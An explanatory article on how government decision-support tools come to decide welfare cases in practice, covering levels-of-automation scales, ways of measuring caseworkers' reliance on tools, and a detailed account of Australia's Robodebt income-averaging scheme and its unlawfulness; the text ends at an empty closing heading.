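# Automation creep: how tools meant to advise come to decide cases

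## Decision-support tools and the people who sign the decisions

Automation creep happens when a tool that an agency introduced to advise its officials comes to determine the outcome of individual cases, while a person still formally makes or signs each decision. It occurs in government offices that handle cases one at a time to pay benefits, allocate hours of home care, sort jobseekers into programmes or look for fraud. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a briefing from a research project in eight European countries, describes tools as different as static decision trees, predictive risk scores and large language models, the text-generating systems behind current chatbots.

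A decision-support tool is software that gives an official a score, classification, recommendation or draft, while the official formally makes the decision. The official is usually a caseworker, who assesses or decides individual cases on the front line. How much the caseworker decides in practice depends on small details of how a file moves through an office, which are easiest to see in a single case.

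### One claim, from intake to appeal

Nora, an invented claimant, cleans offices part-time and has hurt her back. She applies for a disability benefit that goes only to people earning less than €1,000 a month. Her employer pays her €600 every four weeks.

At intake Nora fills in an online form, and software can sort her claim into a queue or flag it for possible fraud or error. An intake officer who opens the file may find that it was flagged because Nora rents a room at the same address as another claimant, and clear the flag. The flag was then a false positive, meaning that the claim looked suspect but was in order. But if flagged claims wait for review and nobody has time to review them, Nora goes without money because of the flag alone.

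Next the agency gathers evidence. It asks for a medical report and payslips, and its computer compares Nora's details with payroll records, a technique called data matching. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, includes such fact-finding among the uses of automated systems because it can influence later decisions. Nora's paydays this month fell on the 1st and the 29th, so the match returns earnings of €1,200. A caseworker can compare that figure with the payslips or ring the employer. This is a verification step, which means checking the tool's input or output against independent evidence before anything happens to the person.

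In the assessment, the caseworker turns evidence into findings about Nora's earnings and her capacity to work. A tool may supply a total, a category, or a risk score, which ranks cases by their estimated likelihood of fraud, error or another outcome. Countries with similar tools differ in what they let officials do with a category. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument places unemployed people in bands by their predicted risk of staying out of work, and a chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023) reports that caseworkers there have little scope to override the band. Caseworkers in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia also use profiling tools but keep ultimate control.

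Nora's caseworker now has to decide her claim. The screen shows "earnings over limit" and a recommendation to refuse. Suppose the law says that the agency *may* disregard earnings that do not reflect a claimant's normal income. The word "may" gives the caseworker discretion, the legal or practical freedom to choose an outcome in light of the individual case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman explains that statutes also create discretion when they offer a range of options or ask whether someone is a "fit and proper person", because the official must then weigh the circumstances. The caseworker can look at Nora's payslips, work out that thirteen payments of €600 a year come to €650 a month, and grant the claim. This would be an override, a decision to depart from the tool's output.

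If he accepts the recommendation instead, the agency sends Nora a notice of refusal, which software can also draft. If he reads the draft, he can still correct it or realise that the reasons make no sense. If he signs without reading it, Nora has to base her challenge on reasons that no person at the agency held.

Her challenge starts with an internal review, in which another official at the agency reconsiders the case. This official can call for fresh evidence and replace the decision, but may also just look at the same €1,200 on the same screen and stop there. In Australia's benefits agency, according to the chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute, administrators short of time often missed the less obvious errors, and internal reviews tended to concentrate on basic ones, such as a mistake about whether the claimant had a partner. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's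 Office (ICO), warns against treating a later review as a substitute for having a person take part in the decision itself. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM stands for automated decision-making) uses "human involvement" for people's role in making the decision and "human intervention" for a review that the affected person can request after a solely automated decision.

An appeal to a tribunal outside the agency comes last. Tribunal members often have the skill to check a calculation in detail, but they see only the people whose cases reach them. In Robodebt, Australia's unlawful automated debt-recovery scheme, external review corrected only 0.05% of the errors. A statute that lets an official substitute a decision for the computer's may also need careful drafting to provide access to a tribunal. *Automated decision making* (2026), the Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's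 guidance for officials who commission legislation, tells them to consider whether the substituted decision is open to merits review, meaning a fresh decision on the facts.

### When advice settles the case

A decision is de facto automated when a person formally makes it but the tool's output determines the outcome in practice. Nora's refusal fits this definition if the caseworker and the reviewer both used the €1,200 figure without checking where it came from.

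In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues that a process remains in effect automated when an official accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The paper's example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. This suggests automation bias but doesn't prove it, since officers may have had their own reasons for agreeing with the tool. Knowing whether they agreed or merely deferred would require knowing what they looked at before they agreed.

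Nora's case required no machine learning, only a record match, an addition and a threshold. Both the EDPS and the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) accept that automated decisions need not involve AI. Her pay problem has a real counterpart in Britain, where the Department for Work and Pensions automated many parts of the means test. According to an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review, a 2020 Human Rights Watch report found that the system could not accurately assess how often people received their wages. A simple rule can constrain a caseworker even more than a learned model does. The caseworker may doubt a risk score of 0.7, but €1,200 against a limit of €1,000 looks like a fact, and the software may have no field for recording that €1,200 is the wrong figure.

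The person who wrote the earnings rule did not decide Nora's case, because they never saw her file. The ICO does not count designing a system as meaningful involvement in the decisions that follow. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on UK data protection law, does treat some rules set in advance as human decisions. When a business settles in advance which payment cards it takes, for example, the system that rejects a card merely applies that decision. This works for payment cards because nothing about the customer needs weighing.

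Power has moved from the person at the desk to the person who wrote the rule. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, an early account of this shift, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) observed that in some large agencies the frontline official had disappeared, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. Automation creep concerns the offices that still have frontline officials.

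### Why agencies adopt the tools

Agencies usually adopt these tools because claims pile up faster than staff can clear them and governments want savings. A spokesperson for Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, quoted in Above the Law's *Skynet But For Welfare* (2019), said that automation improved accuracy, sped up the service and freed staff to support the people who needed it most. Tools have also helped agencies cope with staff cuts. The chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute credits early digitisation in Australia's benefits agency with considerable efficiency gains and with guarding against the worst errors as the agency drastically cut its staff and lost experienced people. But if the budget already deducts the hours a tool is expected to save, staff have no time left to check the tool.

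A more principled reason to use these tools is that officials are inconsistent. Two claimants with the same injury and the same income can get different answers because different officials handled their files, and neither will know. In 2021 a proposal from the agency that runs Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme drew public attention. It would have replaced caseworkers' evaluations with scores from standard tests of functional capacity and used the results to generate one of 400 template budgets. The agency wanted lower staffing costs and shorter processing times, but it also wanted fairer access between disability groups, and between applicants who had good, recent medical reports and those who did not. That second inequity is real, and case-by-case judgment can make it worse, because an official can weigh only what an applicant manages to provide. Critics called the plan "robo-planning"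 and predicted smaller, less individual packages. The agency shelved it that July, at least in that form.

Consistency also makes errors easier to find. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of an inquiry report, records Professor Anton van den Hengel's argument that one can measure how biased a machine is and then correct it, which is much harder with people. The argument has force because an agency can run ten thousand old claims through a formula overnight and compare the results by sex or region, which it could not do with a caseworker. But somebody has to run the test and act on the result, and an Australian research centre on automated decision-making told the same inquiry that controlling bias at the level of outputs had not yet proved effective. A consistent mistake also affects everyone in the same position, so the rule that gets Nora's claim wrong does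 the same to every claimant whose employer pays every four weeks.

Software can help officials decide consistently without deciding for them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests tools that break down the factors an official should consider, link to guidance and require a written record of reasons. The Ombudsman's guide also repeats the 2004 view of Australia's Administrative Review Council that systems that make decisions, unlike those that help an official decide, generally suit only non-discretionary matters. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025) likewise puts discretion and evaluative judgment among the riskier things to automate. An agency that wants software in a discretionary field therefore has good reason to describe it as support, and that description can remain in use after it stops being accurate.

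### Four conditions for a real decision

A human decision is more than a formality when the official has the relevant information, time to consider it, and the authority to depart from the tool's output, and faces no penalty for doing so. The 2025 EDPS paper includes all four conditions, in slightly different terms.

Officials need more information than the software's output. Nora's caseworker needs the payslips, and he needs to know that the software adds up earnings by calendar month. The ICO expects an official to understand a system's logic and limitations and to take into account the data behind the decision. The Dutch data protection authority asks assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those that never entered the algorithm, in July 2025 guidance summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*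 (2025). Having this information doesn't help an official who has only four minutes per file and may not open any of the attached payslips. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) accordingly includes a maximum workload for each shift.

Under the checklist, the task description should explicitly give officials the power to override the tool, and the override buttons should be easy to reach. It is harder to see from outside whether officials are penalised for using that power. The European Data Protection Supervisor holds that they can exercise real control only if they fear no consequences from their organisation, explicit or implicit. Even an extra form, a manager's query or a missed target may be enough to discourage them.

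Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that excessive workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines made it hard for them to do so. It also reports that the way the system presented its results made it difficult to judge whether a category suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up.

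Even when all four conditions are met, an official can still defer to the tool out of habit rather than consider the case. Meeting the conditions should not lead to constant disagreement either, because a good tool rarely needs overriding. The EDPS regards a system that needs frequent human correction as not ready for use. Official policy is seldom this specific. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined policy documents that call for "meaningful" human input and found that none defined the term precisely or in detail.

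Automation creep is the loss of one or more of these conditions, often without announcement. The tool's formal role, the role used to place it on scales of automation, can stay the same. An agency may drop a verification step to get through more cases, let a risk score stop payments before anyone has reviewed them, or withdraw the power to override. It may also keep that power but cut the time per case, discourage disagreement with the tool, or give the official a finished draft to sign.

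## Why automation levels misdescribe practice, and how to measure it

Engineers describe how a person and a machine divide a task by placing it on a scale of levels of automation. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The right-hand column below applies the levels to a benefit claim like Nora's.

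| Level | Division of work | On a benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of execution | The caseworker decides and enters the result |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | The screen lists possible outcomes |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one | The screen lists outcomes and highlights "refuse" |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take | The screen shows only "refuse"; the caseworker issues the decision |
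| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | One click sends the refusal |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and leaves the person time to stop it | The refusal goes out in five days unless the caseworker stops it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports it | The refusal goes out and the caseworker gets a notice |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports it if the person asks | The caseworker can look the refusal up |
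| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports it if the program so determines | The caseworker gets a notice only of unusual refusals |
| 10 | The program determines whether to act and whether to report | The software selects claims to close, and nobody need hear of it |

Nora's caseworker was at level 4, or at level 5 if accepting the recommendation also sent the notice.

Policy documents tend to use three looser labels. A person is "in the loop" when nothing happens until they act, which covers levels 1 to 5. A person is "on the loop" when they supervise a system that acts by itself and can step in, as at level 6. At higher levels the person is "out of the loop", because the system completes the case without them. These labels are a poor guide to how much power the person has. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*,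 observe that researchers often don't specify whether the human in the loop can influence the outcome. In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, "out of the loop" has an older meaning. It describes an operator who is still in charge but has lost track of what the system is doing. A caseworker whose action is formally required can therefore still be out of the loop in this older sense.

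### One tool in two offices

Suppose two benefit offices install the same tool, which recommends granting or refusing each claim. A caseworker has to approve the recommendation before the decision goes out. Both offices are at level 5, with a human in the loop. The first office gives its caseworkers 40 minutes per case and the second gives them 2. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, each caseworker handles about 11 cases in the first office and 225 in the second.

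In the first office, Nora's claim appears on the screen marked "earnings over limit". The caseworker opens the payslips, notices two paydays in one month, rings the employer and grants the claim. In the second office, reading the payslips and making one phone call would take up the time for several other claims, so the caseworker reads just the name, the figure of €1,200 and the recommendation, and approves the refusal. Both offices have the same software, screen and legal powers, but in the second office the tool decides Nora's case.

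A level also omits the other conditions for a real decision, which are information, authority and freedom from penalties. Volume matters too, because an odd pay pattern is harder to notice among 225 files than among 11. Two minutes is sometimes long enough for a review. As the EDPS points out, a reviewer needs less time to confirm that a picture shows a person driving than to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. A caseworker can check a date of birth in two minutes, but not whether a back injury prevents someone from cleaning offices.

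Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, applies a five-level scale of automation to government decisions and finds it useful, but argues that such scales focus on technical functions and often fail to relate them to how people think. Even at the lowest level, where the machine only offers options, a policymaker may simply choose whichever option is listed first.

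### What the critics object to, and what the defenders keep

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and called them counter-productive. In the board's view, the studies focused too much on the computer and too little on how it works with its operator. They also wrongly implied that a vehicle runs at one level for a whole mission. A mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and each can have its own division of labour between computer and operator, which can change during the mission.

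The same is true of a benefit claim. The match against Nora's payroll records ran without anyone's approval, which puts it at level 7 or above, while the recommendation was at level 4 or 5. An agency that calls the whole process "level 4, decision support" describes the recommendation correctly but leaves out the match, which produced the wrong figure.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, took up the board's criticism and added seven reasons. One is that the levels do not reliably form an order, because autonomy can mean self-sufficiency (doing a job without help) or self-directedness (freedom from outside control), and a machine can be low on one and high on the other. They use "over-trust" to describe letting a machine run more freely than its abilities justify. The earnings match fits that description because it could not handle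 four-weekly pay, yet nobody reviewed its result before it became the recommendation.

Another of their reasons is that levels encourage people to believe a machine can take over one activity and leave the rest of the work unchanged. A caseworker who adds up a claimant's earnings by hand must open the payslips, and may notice the dates. Once software does the addition, the caseworker no longer has that reason to open them, so the agency has unintentionally removed a check.

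Some of this criticism is about how others used the scale. The Defense Science Board accepts that Sheridan's levels began as a way to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, and blames later readers for turning them into a development plan. Sheridan agreed, writing in 2018 that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020).

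Defenders of automation levels want to use them for design, at least early on. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, recommends levels at the concept stage, when designers are working out which functions people and machines could feasibly perform, and other methods for later stages. He was summarising a debate in a 2018 journal issue. In that debate, Mica Endsley defended levels as useful but wanted a broader model around them, and Christopher Wickens wanted to refine them.

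Their main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. If that holds generally, a designer can predict this trade-off from the level of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that it holds for complex work. Only 4 of the 18 studies had participants other than students, and those four showed no consistent pattern. In their own experiment, licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full simulator. More automation did not change the operators' routine performance or workload, and their awareness of the situation improved. Jamieson and Skraaning also cite airlines that wrote rigid levels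 into their cockpit policies and then dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that can't be ranked by level. They concede that levels may predict performance in simple work settings. Wickens and colleagues published a five-point critique of their evidence in 2019, but Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their doubts in *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

None of these experiments took place in a benefits office, and the dispute is mostly about something other than who decides cases. A scale could perfectly predict how operators perform in a well-run control room and still not distinguish the 40-minute office from the 2-minute one. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber himself lists among the criticisms that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes. It seems reasonable to keep levels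 for planning a system and to use other evidence to find out who decides once people are using it.

### Measuring reliance

The EDPS proposes that where officials rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume the process is automated and oversee it accordingly. To apply this presumption, someone has to find out how heavily officials rely on the recommendations.

An agency needs to record what its officials do with an algorithm as well as ask them about it, because their attitudes may not match their behaviour. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, reviewed 35 systematic reviews of AI in government and found that some officials distrusted an algorithm but used it anyway, while others trusted it but did not use it.

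The easiest record to collect is the override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the tool's output. A low rate doesn't show whether reviewers are catching errors. A 3% rate could come from a tool that is wrong in 3% of cases and reviewers who catch every error, or from a tool that is wrong in 30% of cases and reviewers who accept nearly every output. A high rate doesn't settle the question either, since reviewers may be overruling correct outputs.

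The override rate is more informative when calculated separately for cases where the tool is wrong and cases where it is right. Careful reviewers override the tool often when it is wrong and rarely when it is right. Reviewers who defer to the tool rarely override it in either case, and reviewers who override at random do so at about the same rate in both.

The software's logs record the time spent on each case and the evidence opened. They can show that a caseworker approved a refusal after 50 seconds without opening the payslips, so she cannot have checked them in that file. The logs are weaker evidence that a caseworker did check the documents, because a file may stay open through lunch. A caseworker who knows that the agency counts opened documents can also open each one without reading it.

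The remaining measure is the difference between the decisions officials make with the tool and those they make without it. This comes closest to showing the tool's influence, because it compares what happened with what the same kind of official would otherwise have done. The EU's Joint Research Centre used this design in an experiment, described by the EDPS, in which some of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals saw an AI system's recommendations and others did not.

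### A thousand cases

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims with yes-or-no outcomes, the tool is wrong in 100. Reviewers override it 30 times, including 20 times when it is wrong.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agrees | 890 | 80 | 970 |
| Reviewer overrides | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

When there are only two possible outcomes, overriding a wrong output corrects an error, and overriding a right output creates one. The reviewers removed 20 errors and added 10, so the total fell from 100 to 90.

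The reviewers did better than chance. They overrode 20% of the wrong outputs and about 1.1% of the right ones, so they were 18 times as likely to override the tool when it was wrong as when it was right. If they had overridden 30 cases at random, about 3 would have been wrong outputs and 27 right ones, and errors would have risen from 100 to 124. But 80 of the 100 people whom the tool got wrong still received a wrong decision after human review. If an agency reported only that two thirds of overrides were correct, the figure would be accurate but would leave out those 80 people.

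In general, review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides fall on wrong outputs. This rule doesn't hold for decisions about quantities. If a tool allots 10 hours of home care a week to someone who needs 20, an override to 14 makes the decision less wrong but still not right, so the agency would have to measure how far each decision is from the right figure.

Tschiatschek and colleagues simulated officials who could change only a limited share of an algorithm's recommendations, and found that they could still substantially alter the results. If all 30 overrides in the example went to a group of 60 claimants, they would change the outcome for half of that group. Zerilli and colleagues also report some evidence that officials follow algorithms selectively, when the output confirms what they already suspected. An agency should therefore break its override rates down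 by type of recommendation and by group of claimants. The overall rate would not show, for example, that caseworkers readily overturn "grant" recommendations but almost never overturn "refuse" recommendations.

### Separating deference from justified agreement

The table cannot show why the reviewers agreed with the 80 wrong outputs. They may have deferred to the tool, or studied the file and made the same mistake because the evidence was misleading. Some may have seen the error and lacked the power to correct it. The 890 correct agreements are just as ambiguous, since a reviewer who approves everything also agrees with every correct output.

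To build the table, an agency needs to know which outputs were wrong. It cannot learn this from appeals, because many people with wrong decisions never appeal. It needs a random sample of cases that experienced officials decide afresh, with the full file but without seeing the tool's output or the original decision. The sample has to be large. At the same error rate, 200 cases would include about 20 wrong outputs, and if reviewers had overridden 4 of them, the true override rate for wrong outputs could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. Where the law gives officials discretion, two competent people may also reach different but equally lawful answers. At least two officials should then decide each sampled case, and the agency should count an output as wrong only if neither could justify it.

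The next step is to have comparable officials decide the same 1,000 cases without the tool. Suppose they get these results:

| Correct decisions | Where the tool is wrong (100) | Where the tool is right (900) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials without the tool | 70 | 810 | 880 |
| Tool alone | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Officials with the tool | 20 | 890 | 910 |

Officials working alone get 70 of the 100 difficult cases right, and officials who see the tool's output get 20 right. The output has led them away from the correct answer in about 50 cases, which is strong evidence of deference. If officials working alone had got only 22 right, the difficulty of the cases would explain the errors, and agreement with the tool would be much weaker evidence of deference.

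In the last column, officials with the tool make 90 errors and officials without it make 120, so the agency can fairly claim that the tool improves decisions overall, even though its officials defer to it. But the people in the first column are worse off with the tool, and they may have something in common, such as an employer who pays every four weeks.

Such a comparison is difficult in practice because withholding the tool from live cases treats claimants differently, and officials who work on copies of closed files know their answers have no effect. An agency can instead ask caseworkers to record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation, then count how often they switch. Because caseworkers have to think about the case first, this method probably shows them at their most independent. The agency can also plant wrong outputs in test files so that it has enough errors to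 study without waiting for them to occur. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, researchers did this with 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the AI system's suggestion was wrong.

Logs help explain the 80 missed errors. If caseworkers opened the payslips in only 5 of those cases, they could not have checked the earnings figure against them in the other 75. If they opened the payslips in 75 and still agreed with the tool, the agency should examine its training or the payslips themselves. The logs should also include overrides that a caseworker started and abandoned, or that a manager reversed. Otherwise, a caseworker who spotted the error but gave up or was overruled is counted as agreeing with the tool.

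These measurements need a baseline. If caseworkers overrode 60% of wrong outputs in the tool's first year and 20% in its fourth, with similar claims and the same software, their reliance on the tool grew even though the level of automation did not change. An agency that starts keeping these records only after complaints arrive can measure how much its officials rely on the tool now, but not whether that reliance has grown since the tool was introduced.

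## Robodebt and the removal of income verification

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The department, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, had long used data matching to compare the earnings recipients declared with those employers reported to the tax office. Officials had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, but under Robodebt it could become a debt unless the recipient explained it.

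Elea Wurth, a partner at the consultancy Deloitte, studied the Robodebt software for the royal commission, a public inquiry into the scheme. According to The New Daily (2023), she found it was a "relatively basic" automation system with no AI.

### The process before and after July 2016

The department had investigated mismatches with tax data since 1991. In *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, Meers, Durvasula and colleagues compare the manual procedure with the online system the department launched in July 2016. They worked for the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The table sets out both procedures. Australia calculates benefits by the fortnight (two weeks).

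| Step | Investigation by an officer | Online system from July 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The department picks the files with the largest and likeliest overpayments | The system writes to people with a mismatch |
| First check | An officer reads the file and asks the recipient for payslips | The recipient goes online and enters past pay for each fortnight |
| Payslips missing | The officer generally requires the employer to supply payroll records | No officer contacts the employer |
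| Payroll records missing | The officer may average annual income, after trying "every possible means" | The system averages annual income once the deadline passes |
| Calculation | The officer types the fortnightly figures into a debt calculator | The system calculates the debt |
| 10% penalty | The officer may add it if satisfied that the recipient had no reasonable excuse | The system adds it, though the recipient can tick a box about "personal factors" |

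Officers could investigate about 20,000 mismatches a year. The online system sent about that many letters every week, which was possible because nobody had to collect payroll records, previously the main verification step.

The formula in the debt calculator stayed the same, but, as Meers and colleagues point out, the quality of the information that went into it changed. The royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found in July 2023 that the proposal put to Cabinet in 2015 left out averaging and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income (overview reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). A tool that officers had used to decide where to look now determined what people owed.

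The department applied the new rule before the website existed. During 2015 it ran a pilot and a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases and they too relied on the tax data to raise a debt if a recipient did not respond.

### How averaging created debts

The law based each payment on what a person had actually earned in that fortnight, so that someone who lost a job got help when the wages stopped. The tax office held only the total each employer had paid the person and the period of employment, which the employer could report as the whole financial year. The system divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period.

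Suppose a single woman without children earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the 2011–12 financial year. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 on Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit at the time. She earns nothing while on benefit and truthfully reports that. Her employer reports $26,000 and gives the whole year as her period of employment. Dividing that amount by 26 gives $1,000 for every fortnight.

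Under the income test of the time, a recipient could earn $62 a fortnight before losing any benefit. She then lost 50 cents for each dollar between $62 and $250, and 60 cents for each dollar above that. On earnings of $1,000, the reduction is:

0.50 × ($250 − $62) + 0.60 × ($1,000 − $250) = $94 + $450 = $544

The full benefit was about $487 a fortnight, so the reduction wipes it out.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
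|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $487 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $0 | $487 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $0 | $0 |
| Alleged overpayment | $0 | $487 |

She owes nothing, but the alleged overpayment over 13 fortnights comes to about $6,330, and the 10% penalty raises it to about $6,960. These figures leave out supplements and smaller concessions in the income test.

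The averaged figure is too low for the first half of the year and too high for the second, but the errors do not cancel out because she claimed benefit only in the second half. If her employer had reported the dates she actually worked, the system would have divided $26,000 by 13 fortnights and found no debt. A woman who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it while on benefit would have had the same tax record, so the annual total cannot show which of the two women owes money.

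Many people on benefits have irregular earnings. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, writing in The Conversation about his report to the royal commission, singles out students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. He found that averaging was completely inconsistent with benefit policy since the 1980s, which governments had repeatedly adjusted for people who moved in and out of work.

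Averaging was also the usual outcome. The department's figures, which the Royal Commission cites, show that by 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Some of them had logged on, seen an employer's name and a correct annual total, and confirmed it. Nobody had warned them that the system would then spread the total across the year and use their answer to raise a debt.

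### Savings targets, the burden of proof and debt collection

The government's May 2015 budget included Robodebt in a package expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from income matching. The plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Officers investigating 20,000 a year would have needed about 43 years to finish. Restoring the old checks would therefore have meant giving up most of the savings. The government instead extended the scheme to five more financial years.

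The savings estimate was also weak because officers had already investigated the 20,000 or so most promising files from each year. The Royal Commission considered that these files had probably yielded most of the money. The remaining mismatches were numerous, but many were small or involved no overpayment.

The design also depended on recipients to do work that officers had done. An officer could legally compel an employer to produce payroll records. A former recipient had to ask for them, sometimes from a business that had closed or a manager they had fallen out with, for periods going back five years or more. When the online system began, the department was telling people on its website to keep payslips for six months. Staff had left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Many letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about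 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could have foreseen that averaging would decide most cases.

Someone who did not answer the department's letter may never have received it, and even if she had, her silence did not show what she earned in a particular fortnight in 2011. The argument for this arrangement rested on recipients' legal duty to report their income, the fact that some had been overpaid, and the department's claim that it averaged income only when a person had not taken the chance to supply better information.

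Once the system had raised a debt, the department could deduct money from a current recipient's payments. It required former recipients to agree to repayments, sent debt collectors after those who did not respond, and could take their tax refunds. Some people first heard of the debt from a collector. The Royal Commission found that others paid money they did not owe because they could not prove the debt was wrong. These payments look the same in an agency's accounts as recoveries of real overpayments, so the money collected was not evidence that the debts were correct.

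### What staff could correct in later versions

By the end of 2016, newspapers were reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong, and the department paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it. The department, now called Services Australia, lists four versions of the scheme: the manual process of 2015, the first online system, Employment Income Confirmation, and Check and Update Past Income. The last two began in early 2017 and October 2018 respectively. According to the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission, there were 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 under Employment Income Confirmation, and 247,459 under Check and Update Past Income. About four in five of these reviews took place after the problems had become public.

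By then, recipients had more help. Meers and colleagues report that the redesigned system accepted bank statements where payslips were unavailable, and that the department had tested it with users. Staff could open the system, talk a recipient through the screens and enter figures for her by phone. The department had to take on many short-term and agency workers to handle enquiries, which reduced the savings.

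These staff could correct an earnings figure once the recipient had produced evidence, but if she had none, the rule still required averaging and they could not change that. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes a passage from the royal commission's report describing automation that could not depart from its fixed business rules.

### "Accurate" debts and an unlawful method

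The Ombudsman investigated the scheme in early 2017 and, in a report that April, criticised its transparency, usability and fairness. The department accepted the recommendations. But the Ombudsman also found that the debts were accurate based on the information the department had when it made each decision, which was the tax data.

This was correct in a narrow sense, since $26,000 divided by 26 is $1,000. But the department had limited the information available by no longer using its power to obtain payroll records. By this standard, an agency can make any debt accurate by declining to look further. Meers and colleagues themselves quote a guideline in which the department acknowledged that averaging could produce debts that were too high or too low.

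The Ombudsman's report did not address whether the law permitted averaging on this scale. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in late 2014 that it might not. In 2017 that department first gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort". When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and said the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns, a claim the Royal Commission found to be untrue. Ministers and officials then used the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

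Some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned. The department found other evidence in those cases, as the tribunal directed, but kept averaging for everyone else. It did not seek an appeal, which might have settled the point. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not cite them. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

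Two court cases ended the practice. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it to nil and so avoided a ruling. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. That September he advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person's income had been steady. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and conceded the second case, brought by Deanna Amato.

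Amato's lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid had relied on the wording of the Social Security Act. Under the provisions quoted in their submissions, a debt arises "if, and only if" a person was not entitled to the benefit she received. An official therefore needs evidence about her entitlement, and her failure to answer a letter is not such evidence. The court stated in its orders, reported by The Canberra Times, that "no probative material" supported the assumption that Amato had earned her annual income in equal fortnightly amounts. The government also conceded that it had unlawfully added the 10% penalty and taken her tax refund.

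In 2023, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It found that the method was unreliable and unlawful, that officials had gone to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings, and that some had colluded to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. It also criticised oversight bodies, including the Ombudsman's office, as ineffective in stopping the scheme.

### Refunds, settlements and findings against officials

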